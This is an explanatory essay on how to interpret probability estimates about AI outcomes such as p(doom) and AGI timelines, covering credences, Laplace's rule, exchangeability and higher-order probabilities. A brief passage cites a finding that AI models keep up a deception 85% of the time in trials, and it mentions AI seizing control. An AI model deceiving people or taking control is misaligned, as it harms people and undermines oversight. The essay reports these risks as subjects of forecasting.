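# Interpreting Probability Estimates About AI Outcomes: Point Estimates, Distributions and Bounds

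## What does a probability of an AI outcome say?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) often make numerical forecasts about its future. Some forecasts are dates, such as the year in which someone will first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person can. Others are probabilities that an event will happen at all. The best known of these is p(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, however that person understands the phrase.

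Such figures reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Axios' companion piece, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), lists other people's figures for p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, puts it at 10–20%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Hinton also told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess".

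### Credence and chance

Philosophers use the word "probability" for several things. *Interpretations of Probability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) distinguishes how strongly evidence supports a claim, how confident a particular person is in it, and how strongly a physical system tends to produce a result. A person's degree of confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, is called a credence. A probability that belongs to a process is called a chance. For example, a radium atom has some chance of decaying within a thousand years, regardless of what anyone believes about it.

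Probabilities that describe the world and probabilities that describe a person's confidence often appear together, which makes them easy to confuse. *Probability and Chance*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a listener who packs a lantern after a forecaster announces a 90% chance of a hurricane. The article treats the 90% as a description of features of the local weather, and the listener's confidence that the storm will come as a separate probability.

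The usual way to make a credence exact is through betting. Your credence in an event is 10% if you regard 10 cents as the fair price, whether you are buying or selling, for a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. You don't have to place the bet, which matters for catastrophes because the winner may have no use for the money. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.

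Betting prices also give a minimal standard of consistency. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that there will be an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a credence of 0.8 that there won't be. At those prices, a trader can buy a ticket on each outcome from her for 90 cents in total. One of the tickets will pay a dollar, so she is certain to lose 10 cents. To rule out sure losses of this kind, her two credences must add up to 1, and her credences in general must obey the rules of probability. Those rules allow her a credence of 0.1 or 0.9 in a catastrophe, as long as she gives the remainder to the other outcome.

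If you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance. The philosopher David Lewis stated this in 1980 as the Principal Principle. In simplified form, it is C(A | ch(A) = x) = x, which means that your initial credence in A, supposing the chance of A is x, should also be x. The principle no longer applies if you have better information than the chance, for example because you have already seen how a coin landed.

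For a statement such as "10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100", there is no known chance to defer to, because the twenty-first century will happen only once. On the simplest frequency theory, the probability of an outcome is the share of cases in which it occurred, so a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. Richard von Mises, who defined probability through endless sequences of trials, accepted that his theory did not apply to single cases and held that one person's "probability of death" is a phrase without meaning. Other philosophers allow chances in single cases, as physical tendencies of a particular situation. On their view there may well be a chance of an AI catastrophe, but nobody can measure it. Whichever theory is right, someone who says 10% can only report her credence, or how confident she is, perhaps after guessing at the chance.

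Two people can therefore give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, because they may have different information. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine that flips coins. An onlooker gives heads a probability of 50%. A robot with sharp eyes and a good grasp of physics, watching the machine prepare to flip the same coin, might predict the result with 90% accuracy.

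Some critics think this is what is wrong with p(doom). *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay, compares it with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who in 1662 used London's parish death records to estimate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could redo Graunt's sums and check his estimate against the next year's records. No such records exist for human extinction, and the essay concludes that p(doom) figures are evidence only about the people who give them, not about the world. That conclusion is too strong, because a state of mind can rest on good evidence, and a well-informed person's confidence is useful to others. Widely accepted probabilities also involve judgement. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in a passage reproduced in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025), argues that weather forecasts and published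 health risks are also built from judgements and often doubtful assumptions. However, weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the outcome every day and correct their methods, which people estimating p(doom) cannot do.

### Events and quantities

"Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" has two possible answers, so one number can express a person's whole opinion about it. If she gives 10% to yes, she gives the remaining 90% to no.

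The year in which someone first builds AGI is an unknown quantity, so a full forecast of it is a probability distribution. The same is true of a benchmark score or a company's revenue. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% probability to AGI before 2029, 50% to AGI before 2037 and 95% to AGI before 2070. Her median is the start of 2037, and her central 90% credible interval runs from the start of 2029 to the start of 2070. Each deadline also defines a yes-or-no event, such as AGI before 2037, and the distribution gives its probability.

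Forecasts of when an event will happen are complicated by the possibility that it never will. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives before 2040 if it arrives at all, then her overall probability of AGI before 2040 is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Her median arrival date is 2040 if she assumes that AGI will arrive, and later if she does not. A reader who does not know which median she reported can misread her forecast by many years.

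A 90% credible interval is a range that has a 90% probability of containing the unknown quantity, under a person's beliefs or a model. A 90% confidence interval, common in classical statistics, comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true value in 90% of repeated samples. This does not mean that a particular range has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

A credible interval for the year AGI arrives is easy to understand because the year can be observed. If AGI arrives in 2041, everyone can check whether 2041 lies inside the interval. An interval for a probability is harder to interpret. Suppose someone says, "I am 90% sure that the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is between 5% and 20%." Anyone alive in 2101 will know whether a catastrophe happened, but they won't be able to observe a true probability, such as 7% or 12%. The statement has no definite meaning until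 the speaker says what quantity she thinks lies between 5% and 20%.

An interval for a probability is easy to interpret when the probability is a frequency, such as the share of London children in Graunt's day who died before the age of six, or the long-run frequency of heads for a coin of unknown bias. It is harder to interpret for a one-off event. Hinton's 10–20% looks like an interval, as does the 10–25% that Axios gives for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But neither range comes with a level, such as 90%, or any account of how likely the values within it are. The ranges may only reflect rounding, and it would be a mistake to treat them as credible intervals.

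### Randomness and ignorance

People can be unsure because a process is random or because they do not know enough about it. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains the difference with a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). You have seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and you do not know what is on the other three. You are about to roll the die, and you want a star.

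Part of your uncertainty comes from the roll and would remain even if you inspected every face. This is called aleatory uncertainty. The rest is epistemic uncertainty about the hidden faces, which you could remove by turning the die over. One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so you might reasonably give a star a probability of 1/3. A friend who had inspected all six faces and counted two stars would also give 1/3.

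Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes far more from ignorance than from randomness. He cites evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, a figure that repeated trials can measure. But experts are mostly ignorant about when a model would begin to deceive people outside a laboratory and how society would respond. He concludes that probability is often the wrong tool for the subject. Yudkowsky would reject that inference because he thinks probabilities express ignorance. They disagree much less about the facts, since both could accept that someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is mainly expressing ignorance rather than describing a random process.

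The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the observer. The toss looks random to the onlooker at the coin-flipping machine, but most of that randomness comes from physics that the robot has worked out and the onlooker has not.

### Which event?

None of this helps if the event is unclear, as it usually is with p(doom). Axios notes that some people mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A widely used definition of existential catastrophe, from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is wider still and includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if nobody dies. Isaac King, in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), notes that dates and conditions also vary. The term can mean the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within eighty to two hundred. It can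 also mean the probability that we die shortly after AGI, or after superintelligence, assuming someone builds it. King adds that many people use the term for dangers unrelated to AI, such as nuclear war.

These events have different probabilities even for a single person. One imaginary forecaster could hold the following credences without inconsistency.

| Event | Credence |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2035 | 1% |
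| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100 | 12% |
| AI destroys humanity's long-term potential in any way by 2100 | 15% |
| AI causes extinction or permanent loss of human control by 2100, if someone builds AGI by then | 20% |

A later deadline or a broader outcome can only raise the probability, because the wider event contains the narrower one. The last row instead gives a probability conditional on AGI by 2100. If this forecaster gives AGI by 2100 a 60% probability and thinks that losing control requires it, her unconditional probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, the figure in the third row. She could call any of the five figures her p(doom), so an interviewer who asked for it without defining the term might get 1% or 20%.

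A comment under King's post gives an example of this in conversation. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity loses power to AI systems, while Bob says that his is 5%, meaning that AI systems kill everyone. Both think that a loss of power is very likely and neither is especially worried about mass killing, so they more or less agree on the facts. The two numbers don't show their actual disagreement, which is about whether building AI is worth losing power.

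It is easy to make the same mistake with published figures. Axios sets Hubinger's "over 10%" beside Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Amodei's covers much more than extinction and, as quoted, has no deadline. The two figures therefore don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic.

Differences in wording explain only part of the spread. The Cosmos Institute reports that the investor Marc Andreessen puts p(doom) at 0%, and it is hard to think of a definition that would reconcile this with Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Still, the gap between two people's numbers doesn't measure how far they disagree unless they have agreed on an outcome, a deadline and any conditions.

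### Two people who say 10%

Suppose two people each give a 10% probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2101, with no further conditions. One has spent years on the question, worked through the arguments on both sides and changed her mind several times. The other first heard the question a minute ago, and 10% seemed about right.

Someone who reaches 10% after long study and someone who quickly guesses 10% have the same credence by the betting definition, because both regard 10 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the outcome happens. Yet most people would want to treat the two answers differently. Spiegelhalter, quoted in FlowingData's *Probability does not exist*, gives 50–50 both for a coin he has examined carefully and for one that a shady character has just produced, but he feels more justified in the first judgement. Lohn observes that an expert who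 gives 25% for an AI outcome may be claiming to have no ignorance about it, or may have almost no evidence either way. According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show how much evidence supports it.

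## How does a coin of unknown bias differ from a coin known to be fair?

Suppose you have closely examined one coin and have no doubt that it is fair. A second coin is bent, and you have no idea how often it lands heads. Your credence that the fair coin will land heads on its next flip is 50%. Your credence for the bent coin is also 50%, because you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. These estimates are equal but based on different amounts of knowledge, like those of the two people who both say 10%. With coins, you can write down exactly how that knowledge differs.

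A coin's bias here means its chance of landing heads, so a fair coin has a bias of 0.5. In *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky considers a coin that you know is biased, though you don't know in which direction. He still assigns heads a probability of 0.5, even though that is the only bias he can rule out, because the probability is his credence, not the coin's chance.

To describe what you know about the bent coin, you need a probability distribution over its possible biases. A distribution over the possible values of a probability is called a second-order distribution. For the fair coin, this distribution puts all of the probability on 0.5. For the bent coin, the simplest choice is a uniform distribution, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. You would then give a 10% probability to a bias between 0.2 and 0.3, and the same to one between 0.8 and 0.9.

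According to the Principal Principle, if you knew the bias, your credence in heads should equal it. Since you don't know it, you take the average of the possible biases, weighting each by how probable you think it is. Under the uniform distribution, this average is 0.5.

### The beta distribution and Laplace's rule

The uniform distribution belongs to a family, the beta distributions, that makes it easy to learn from flips. Write θ for the bias. The distribution Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers, has a density proportional to

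θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1).

When a and b are both 1, this expression is the same for every θ, so Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. Larger values of a shift the distribution towards heads, and larger values of b towards tails. The average bias is a/(a + b).

Suppose you see h heads and t tails. If the bias were θ, that particular run of flips would have had probability θ^h × (1 − θ)^t. To apply Bayes' rule, you multiply your old density by this probability and rescale the result so that it adds up to 1. The exponents add, so the new density is Beta(a + h, b + t). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model.

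If you start from the uniform distribution, the credence you should have in heads on the next flip is

(h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, derives it in two ways. One uses the fact that the integral of θ^h × (1 − θ)^t from 0 to 1 is h! t!/(h + t + 1)!. The probability of another head is the same integral with one more factor of θ, divided by the original:

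[(h + 1)! t!/(h + t + 2)!] ÷ [h! t!/(h + t + 1)!] = (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

After 4 heads and 26 tails, for example, the next flip has a 5/32 probability of heads.

The other derivation needs no calculus. Suppose you roll a billiard ball along a table. The position where it stops is like an unknown bias, because the probability that a later ball stops to its left equals the share of the table on that side. You then roll five more balls, and two stop to the left of the first ball and three to the right. The six balls leave seven gaps, counting the two ends. All orders of the balls are equally likely, so the next ball is equally likely to land in each gap. Three of the gaps are to the left of the first ball, so the probability of "left" is 3/7. Laplace's rule also gives (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 3/7.

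### Where the two coins part

After three heads in a row, your distribution for the bent coin is Beta(4, 1), and your credence in a fourth head is 4/5. For the fair coin, your credence in heads is still 1/2, however many heads you have seen.

The coins also differ before you flip them. To find the probability that the bent coin will land heads ten times running, multiply the probabilities that Laplace's rule gives at each step:

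1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

A fair coin has a 1/1,024 probability of landing heads ten times in a row. For a bent coin whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the figure is 1/11, about 93 times as high, even though both coins had the same 50% probability of heads on the first flip. Under the uniform distribution, every possible number of heads in n flips has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), as Zabell explains in *The Rule of Succession* (1989). The bent coin is therefore just as likely to give ten heads in ten flips as five, while a fair coin gives exactly five about 25% of the time.

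Two flips of the bent coin have a 1/3 probability of giving two heads, 1/3 of two tails and 1/3 of one of each. For the fair coin these probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If you score heads as 1 and tails as 0, the correlation between two flips of the bent coin is (1/3 − 1/4) ÷ 1/4 = 1/3, while for the fair coin it is zero. One flip of the bent coin doesn't physically affect the next, and if you knew the coin's bias you would treat its flips as independent. They are correlated for you only because each flip is evidence about the bias, which affects every other flip.

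A coin that has landed heads and tails equally often over many flips is almost like the fair one. If you start with a uniform distribution over the coin's bias and then see 499 heads and 499 tails, your distribution becomes Beta(500, 500), which is a narrow peak around 0.5.

| | Fair coin | Well-tested coin | Bent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution over the bias | All on 0.5 | Beta(500, 500) | Beta(1, 1) |
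| Central 95% credible interval for the bias | 50% exactly | About 47–53% | 2.5–97.5% |
| Heads on the next flip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two heads in a row | 25% | 25.02% | 33.3% |
| Ten heads in a row | 1 in 1,024 | About 1 in 979 | 1 in 11 |
| Heads on the next flip, after three heads | 50% | 50.15% | 80% |
| Correlation between two flips | 0 | 0.001 | 0.333 |

A single head raises your credence that the bent coin's next toss will be heads from 50% to 67%. You would need to see 250 heads in a row to raise it to 60% for the well-tested coin.

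### Exchangeability

So far we have assumed that the bent coin has a true but unknown bias. Some philosophers doubt that chances exist, but the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that these philosophers can still describe the difference between the two coins.

De Finetti started from beliefs about flips. You regard flips as exchangeable if your credence in any particular sequence depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order. The bent coin's flips meet this condition. Your probability for heads, tails, heads, heads is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, and it stays the same if you move the tail to any other position.

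De Finetti proved in 1931 that if you regard an endless series of flips as exchangeable, there is a distribution F over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the results of the first n flips in order, and k is the number of heads among them. This means that your credences about the flips are exactly those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed bias and whose uncertainty about that bias is F. For the fair coin, F puts everything on 0.5. For the bent coin, F is uniform.

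The theorem doesn't require you to believe in the bias. If you regard the flips as exchangeable, you must be certain that the share of heads will settle at some value in the long run, and you can read F as your distribution for that value. You can also treat F as a compact way of writing down your credences about sequences of flips. Zabell thinks the theorem answers the old complaint that "probabilities of probabilities" make no sense, because it starts from ordinary credences about observable events.

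The same credences determine your fair prices for bets. A ticket that pays a dollar if the next two flips are both heads is worth 25 cents to you with the fair coin and 33 cents with the bent one. A ticket that pays a dollar if a single flip lands heads is worth 50 cents with either coin, whether it is the first flip or the hundredth, so a trader who asked you only about single flips would find no difference between the coins.

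The theorem requires an endless series, or at least one that you could imagine continuing. Suppose an urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and you draw both. White then black is as probable as black then white, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of biased coins gives these probabilities, since two draws of the same colour are impossible. The version of the theorem for finite series replaces the coins with urns. Your credences are then those of someone who picks an urn at random from several with different contents and draws every ball from it.

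The philosopher C. D. Broad used an urn of this kind in 1918. He assumed that every possible mix of black and white balls was equally likely, and supposed that m balls drawn without replacement were all black. The probability that the next ball is black is then (m + 1)/(m + 2), however many balls the urn held at the start. This is Laplace's rule again. Two Swiss scholars, Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier, had found the same result in 1799. The agreement between the urn and the bent coin looked like a coincidence until exchangeability explained it. Both give an exchangeable sequence and make every number of successes equally likely, so any given sequence has the same probability under both. The statistician Briggs reaches the beta-binomial model in this way in *Laplace Was Right*, without introducing an unknown bias.

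Exchangeability is still a judgement about the world, and it can be a bad one. If the stranger is learning to control the coin as he flips it, later flips will differ from earlier ones. Laplace's rule would then leave out the most useful evidence you have, which is the order of the flips.

### Jaynes's A_p distribution

The physicist E. T. Jaynes came to second-order distributions through a different problem. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, explains probability by describing a robot that reasons from incomplete information. His chapter *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003) begins with the practical problem that the robot has to search through everything it has ever learned each time it faces a new question. People instead remember their conclusions and forget most of the details that led to them, and Jaynes wanted the robot to be able to do the same.

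His solution was to introduce, for any statement A, a set of further statements A_p, one for every number p between 0 and 1. Each is defined by the rule

P(A | A_p, E) = p,

where E is any other evidence. Roughly, A_p is the statement that the probability of A is p whatever else you learn. The robot then stores a density over these statements, which Jaynes wrote as (A_p | E). Its ordinary probability for A is the average

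P(A | E) = ∫₀¹ p (A_p | E) dp.

Someone who has examined a penny and found it honest will give heads a probability of 1/2. Jaynes also gave about 1/2 to the statement that there was once life on Mars, but said that his internal state of knowledge was very different. The density for the penny is a narrow peak at 1/2. The density for Mars is spread out, and a good piece of evidence could move the probability a long way. It is less obvious what the density for Mars describes, since Mars is a single case and there is no long run in which to count how often life occurred.

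*The Ap Distribution*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer criticalpoints, adds a more extreme case. Suppose you know that a coin always lands the same way, but not which way. Your density has two spikes, with half the weight at p = 0 and half at p = 1. Your credence in heads is 50%, but after one flip you will know the result of every later flip.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether Jaynes had added anything. One pointed out that the A_p distribution is what statistics textbooks call a distribution over an unknown parameter. Another replied that Jaynes had extended the idea beyond coins, so that a reasoner could summarise a large body of evidence about any statement in a single curve and update it as new evidence arrived. The first reader is right about coins, at least, because for the bent coin A_p serves the same purpose as the statement that the bias is p.

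### Does the difference need a new kind of probability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that someone who applies Laplace's rule to a coin and someone who is certain the coin is fair have different probability distributions over sequences of flips. They assign the same probability to heads on each flip taken separately, but those probabilities don't determine the probability of a sequence, just as knowing how many people in a town own a dog and how many own a cat doesn't tell you how many own both. Yudkowsky was replying to David Chapman, who had used a puzzle about gambling machines to argue that a single probability can leave out something a decision needs.

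On this view, the distribution over sequences determines how easily an estimate moves. It implies that three heads will move the estimate for the bent coin to 80% and leave the estimate for the fair coin at 50%, so the 50% doesn't need an extra label to show how firm it is.

Yudkowsky is right about coins, and de Finetti's theorem shows why. If the flips are exchangeable, any statement about your distribution over the bias translates into a statement about your credences in sequences of flips, and vice versa. This second-order distribution is still useful because it is much shorter. Ten flips have 1,024 possible sequences, and each further flip doubles that number, but a beta distribution gives you the probability of every sequence from just two numbers. You can't recover those two numbers from the 50% probability of heads alone.

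### When there are few flips

The bent coin's 80% after three heads depends on the uniform distribution you started with, which is called your prior. Other priors are also reasonable. A common one is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), which gives more weight to biases near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle. It changes Laplace's rule to (h + 1/2)/(h + t + 1).

Both formulas are special cases of a rule from the English logician W. E. Johnson, which Zabell also describes. With two possible outcomes, the rule gives (h + k)/(h + t + 2k), where k can be any positive number. This is like adding k imaginary heads and k imaginary tails to the real ones. The value of k is 1 in Laplace's formula, 1/2 under the Jeffreys prior, and 500 for the well-tested coin.

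| Flips seen | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Beta(500, 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 heads, no tails | 80% | 87.5% | 50.1% |
| No heads, 10 tails | 8.3% | 4.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 heads, 26 tails | 15.6% | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| 600 heads, 400 tails | 60.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The choice between the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior can change the estimated probability of heads by 7.5 percentage points after three flips, but it makes no practical difference after a thousand.

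The uniform prior assumes quite a lot, though it can seem to assume nothing. In his own example, Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. People have mocked him for this ever since, though he immediately added that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. Yudkowsky argues that even in Laplace's time, "the sun always rises" and "the sun never rises" deserved more weight than any particular frequency in between, and a uniform prior gives them no special weight.

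It gives a bias of exactly 1 a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. After a million heads in a row, you would still be certain that the coin would eventually land tails. Under the same assumptions, Laplace's 5,000 years of sunrises give a probability of only 56% that the sun will rise every day for the next 4,000 years.

In 1919, Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch suggested fixing this by putting some probability on the extreme values themselves. Suppose you give a 1% probability to the bent coin having heads on both sides, and spread the other 99% evenly over the biases from 0 to 1. After ten heads, your credence that it has two heads is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/11) = 10%. After 100 heads, it is about 50%.

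The philosopher John Norton has a more basic objection to Laplace's rule. The rule always returns a precise probability, even when the facts don't support that precision, in which case the number may be an artefact of the assumptions. The table gives this objection some support. If all you know is that something has failed to happen ten times, 8.3% and 4.5% are equally precise, and you would have trouble explaining why you preferred one.

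For an event that has never happened, collecting more data doesn't remove the relative difference between estimates based on these priors. After 1,000 tails and no heads, the uniform prior gives the next flip about a 0.10% probability of heads and the Jeffreys prior gives about 0.05%. The absolute gap is tiny, but the first estimate is still about twice the second, and it remains so however long the run of tails gets.

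## What is the distribution over when the event can happen only once?

A distribution over a bent coin's bias has a clear meaning because you can flip the coin as often as you like, whereas an AI catastrophe can happen only once.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% probability to an AI catastrophe within ten years. Her figure depends on whether AI research faces a bottleneck that will slow it down. She puts the risk at 3% if the bottleneck is real and 15% if it isn't, and she is 75% confident that it is real, so her overall probability is 0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 15% = 6%. If her probability is 6%, it isn't obvious what could turn out to be 3% or 15%, even though it seems natural to say that she has a distribution over the probability of catastrophe, with three quarters of the weight on 3% and a quarter on 15%.

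### Can a credence be uncertain?

Yudkowsky argues in *Probability is in the Mind* that probabilities exist only in people's minds. If he is right, the forecaster can't be unsure about the "real probability" of a catastrophe, because the only probability involved is her own credence, which she knows.

Leonard Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, rejected second-order probabilities but saw their appeal. He noticed that people feel sure of some of their probabilities and unsure of others. Suppose someone considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks that getting four or five heads is more likely than getting heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because the first implies a probability of 6/32 for four or five heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two tosses. Most people would keep the first opinion and drop the second,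 and Savage complained that his theory could not express why. He was tempted to say that people give the first opinion a higher second-order probability.

One obstacle, which Savage credited to Max Woodbury, is that the second-order distribution collapses to its average. If you are unsure whether the probability of an event is 3% or 15%, and you give those figures weights of 75% and 25%, then your probability for the event is 6%. Another obstacle is an infinite regress. If doubt about a probability calls for a second-order probability, then doubt about the second-order probability calls for a third-order one, and so on. Stopping at any level looks arbitrary. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) points out that it is odd to be uncertain about a probability and yet certain how likely each of its possible values is.

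The philosopher Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, writes the collapse as

P(w) = Σᵢ PP(Pᵢ) × Pᵢ(w),

where w is a possible state of the world, each Pᵢ is a candidate probability function, and PP(Pᵢ) is the second-order probability that Pᵢ is the correct one. A cunning opponent could profit from anyone who broke this rule. Kyburg concluded that second-order probabilities contribute nothing conceptually, because a single joint distribution over the candidates and the states of the world can always replace them.

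However, the joint distribution keeps the information that people want from a second-order one. A ticket that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe is worth 6 cents to the forecaster. It is also worth 6 cents to a colleague who agrees that the bottleneck is 75% likely but thinks it makes no difference to the risk. A ticket that pays a dollar only if there is a catastrophe and the bottleneck doesn't exist is worth 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 cents to the forecaster but only 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 cents to her colleague. No bet on the catastrophe alone would reveal this difference in their beliefs. Sequences of flips revealed the difference between the coins, and for a one-off event, other facts about the world can take the place of the other flips.

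### Unknown facts that affect the risk

The simplest reading of the forecaster's distribution is that it is over states of the world. If H₁ to Hₙ are the possible states, exactly one of which is true, then her credence in a catastrophe A is

P(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ).

The 3% and 15% in this formula are credences in a catastrophe given some fact about AI research, and the 75% and 25% are credences about that fact, so none of them is a probability of a probability. Someone else might divide the possibilities by whether alignment is easy, meaning whether developers can readily get advanced AI systems to pursue the goals they intend. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise treats higher-order probabilities in general as conditional expectations within an ordinary model. The regress also stops, because if the forecaster doubts her 75%,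 she can add the facts it depends on to the list without needing a new kind of probability.

Judea Pearl's *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) develops this reading from a suggestion by de Finetti. On Pearl's account, you are unsure of a probability when you know of conditions that are fairly likely to hold and would change it substantially if they did. His example is a coin made in the basement of an unscrupulous gambler. You might give an 80% probability to the coin being fair, 10% to it having a 60% chance of heads, and 10% to it having a 40% chance of heads. Your probability of heads is then 50%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4.5 percentage points. An ordinary coin from your pocket could also be loaded, but this is so unlikely that the spread is close to zero.

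The same method works for events that happen only once. Pearl borrows de Finetti's example of a man who doesn't want to give a single probability that a football team will win its next game. The probability depends on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players will get a bonus. In Pearl's figures, it ranges from 40% if all three go badly to 70% if all three go well. Averaging over the eight combinations gives 53%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If the man then learns that the star will play and that the weather report points to a wet field, his probability rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

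The weakness of this reading is that the spread depends on which conditions the forecaster lists. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of conditions can produce almost any spread without changing the credence. Suppose the forecaster thinks alignment is as likely to be easy as hard, whether or not the bottleneck exists. With the bottleneck, she puts the risk at 1% if alignment is easy and 5% if it is hard. Without it, she puts the risk at 2% and 28%. Her overall credence is 6% either way, but her estimates range from 3% to 15% if she lists only the bottleneck, and from 1% to 28% if she also lists the difficulty of alignment.

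| Facts she treats as unknown | Possible risks (weights in brackets) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% (100%) | 6% | 0 points |
| The bottleneck | 3% (75%), 15% (25%) | 6% | 5.2 points |
| The bottleneck and the difficulty of alignment | 1% (37.5%), 2% (12.5%), 5% (37.5%), 28% (12.5%) | 6% | 8.5 points |
| Everything that settles the outcome | 0% (94%), 100% (6%) | 6% | 23.7 points |

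Pearl tried to restrict the choice of which facts to vary by excluding the consequences of an event. If a hidden bell rings only when a coin lands heads, hearing it would move your credence in heads to 100%, but few people would say the bell makes them less sure of the 50% beforehand. He also left out causes too fine for everyday discussion, such as the exact speed and spin of the coin. Even so, he accepted that a person's sense of confidence can vary with the assumptions she happens to spell out. People mostly agree on which causes of a coin toss are worth listing, but not on which causes of an AI catastrophe are, so anyone who reports a range of 3–15% needs to say which facts she is varying.

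They also disagree about how much they could learn about those causes in time. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, contrasts AI with asteroids. Scientists agree on how orbits work, so routine observations move their estimates of the chance of an impact towards the same figure, even if nobody has seen one. The post argues that rival theories of AI risk fit the evidence so far equally well. If so, by Bayes' rule, that evidence doesn't change the theories' relative odds, and more of the same data won't either. A commenter replied that people on both sides rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and that there is plenty of evidence about those subjects. The commenter seems right about causes like the bottleneck, since a slowdown in research would be evidence that it exists. The post's argument is stronger for theories that differ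 only about what AI systems would do once powerful enough to take over.

### What she will think later

The forecaster might instead be predicting her own future opinion. If she expects to find out about the bottleneck next year, she expects her credence by then to be 3% or 15%. Unlike a "true probability" of catastrophe, her later credence is something she will be able to observe. Her credence today must equal the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

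P₀(A) = Σᵢ qᵢ × P₀(P₁(A) = qᵢ),

where P₀ is her credence now, P₁ is her later credence and the qᵢ are its possible values. *Redesigning quantum theory* (2026) derives this rule from a principle called Reflection, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to Reflection, P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r. In other words, on the supposition that you will later have a credence of r, you should have a credence of r now.

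Suppose she broke the rule by saying 10% today, while giving a 75% probability to ending up at 3% and 25% to ending up at 15%. A trader could sell her a dollar ticket on catastrophe for 10 cents and later buy it back at whatever price she then considers fair. He also pays her 3 cents for a side bet that gives him 12 cents if her credence rises to 15%. She considers this fair because 25% of 12 cents is 3 cents. If her credence falls to 3%, he has received 10 cents and paid 6. If it rises to 15%, he has received 22 cents and paid 18. He gains 4 cents either way.

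The rule allows her to think her credence will probably fall. For example, a 75% chance of falling by 3 points balances a 25% chance of rising by 9. But she can't keep today's figure if she expects her credence to fall on average. She also shouldn't change today's figure just because she has imagined the evidence she might see. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, show that the rule follows from the law of total probability. They note that statisticians call such a series of credences a martingale, a term for a fair game.

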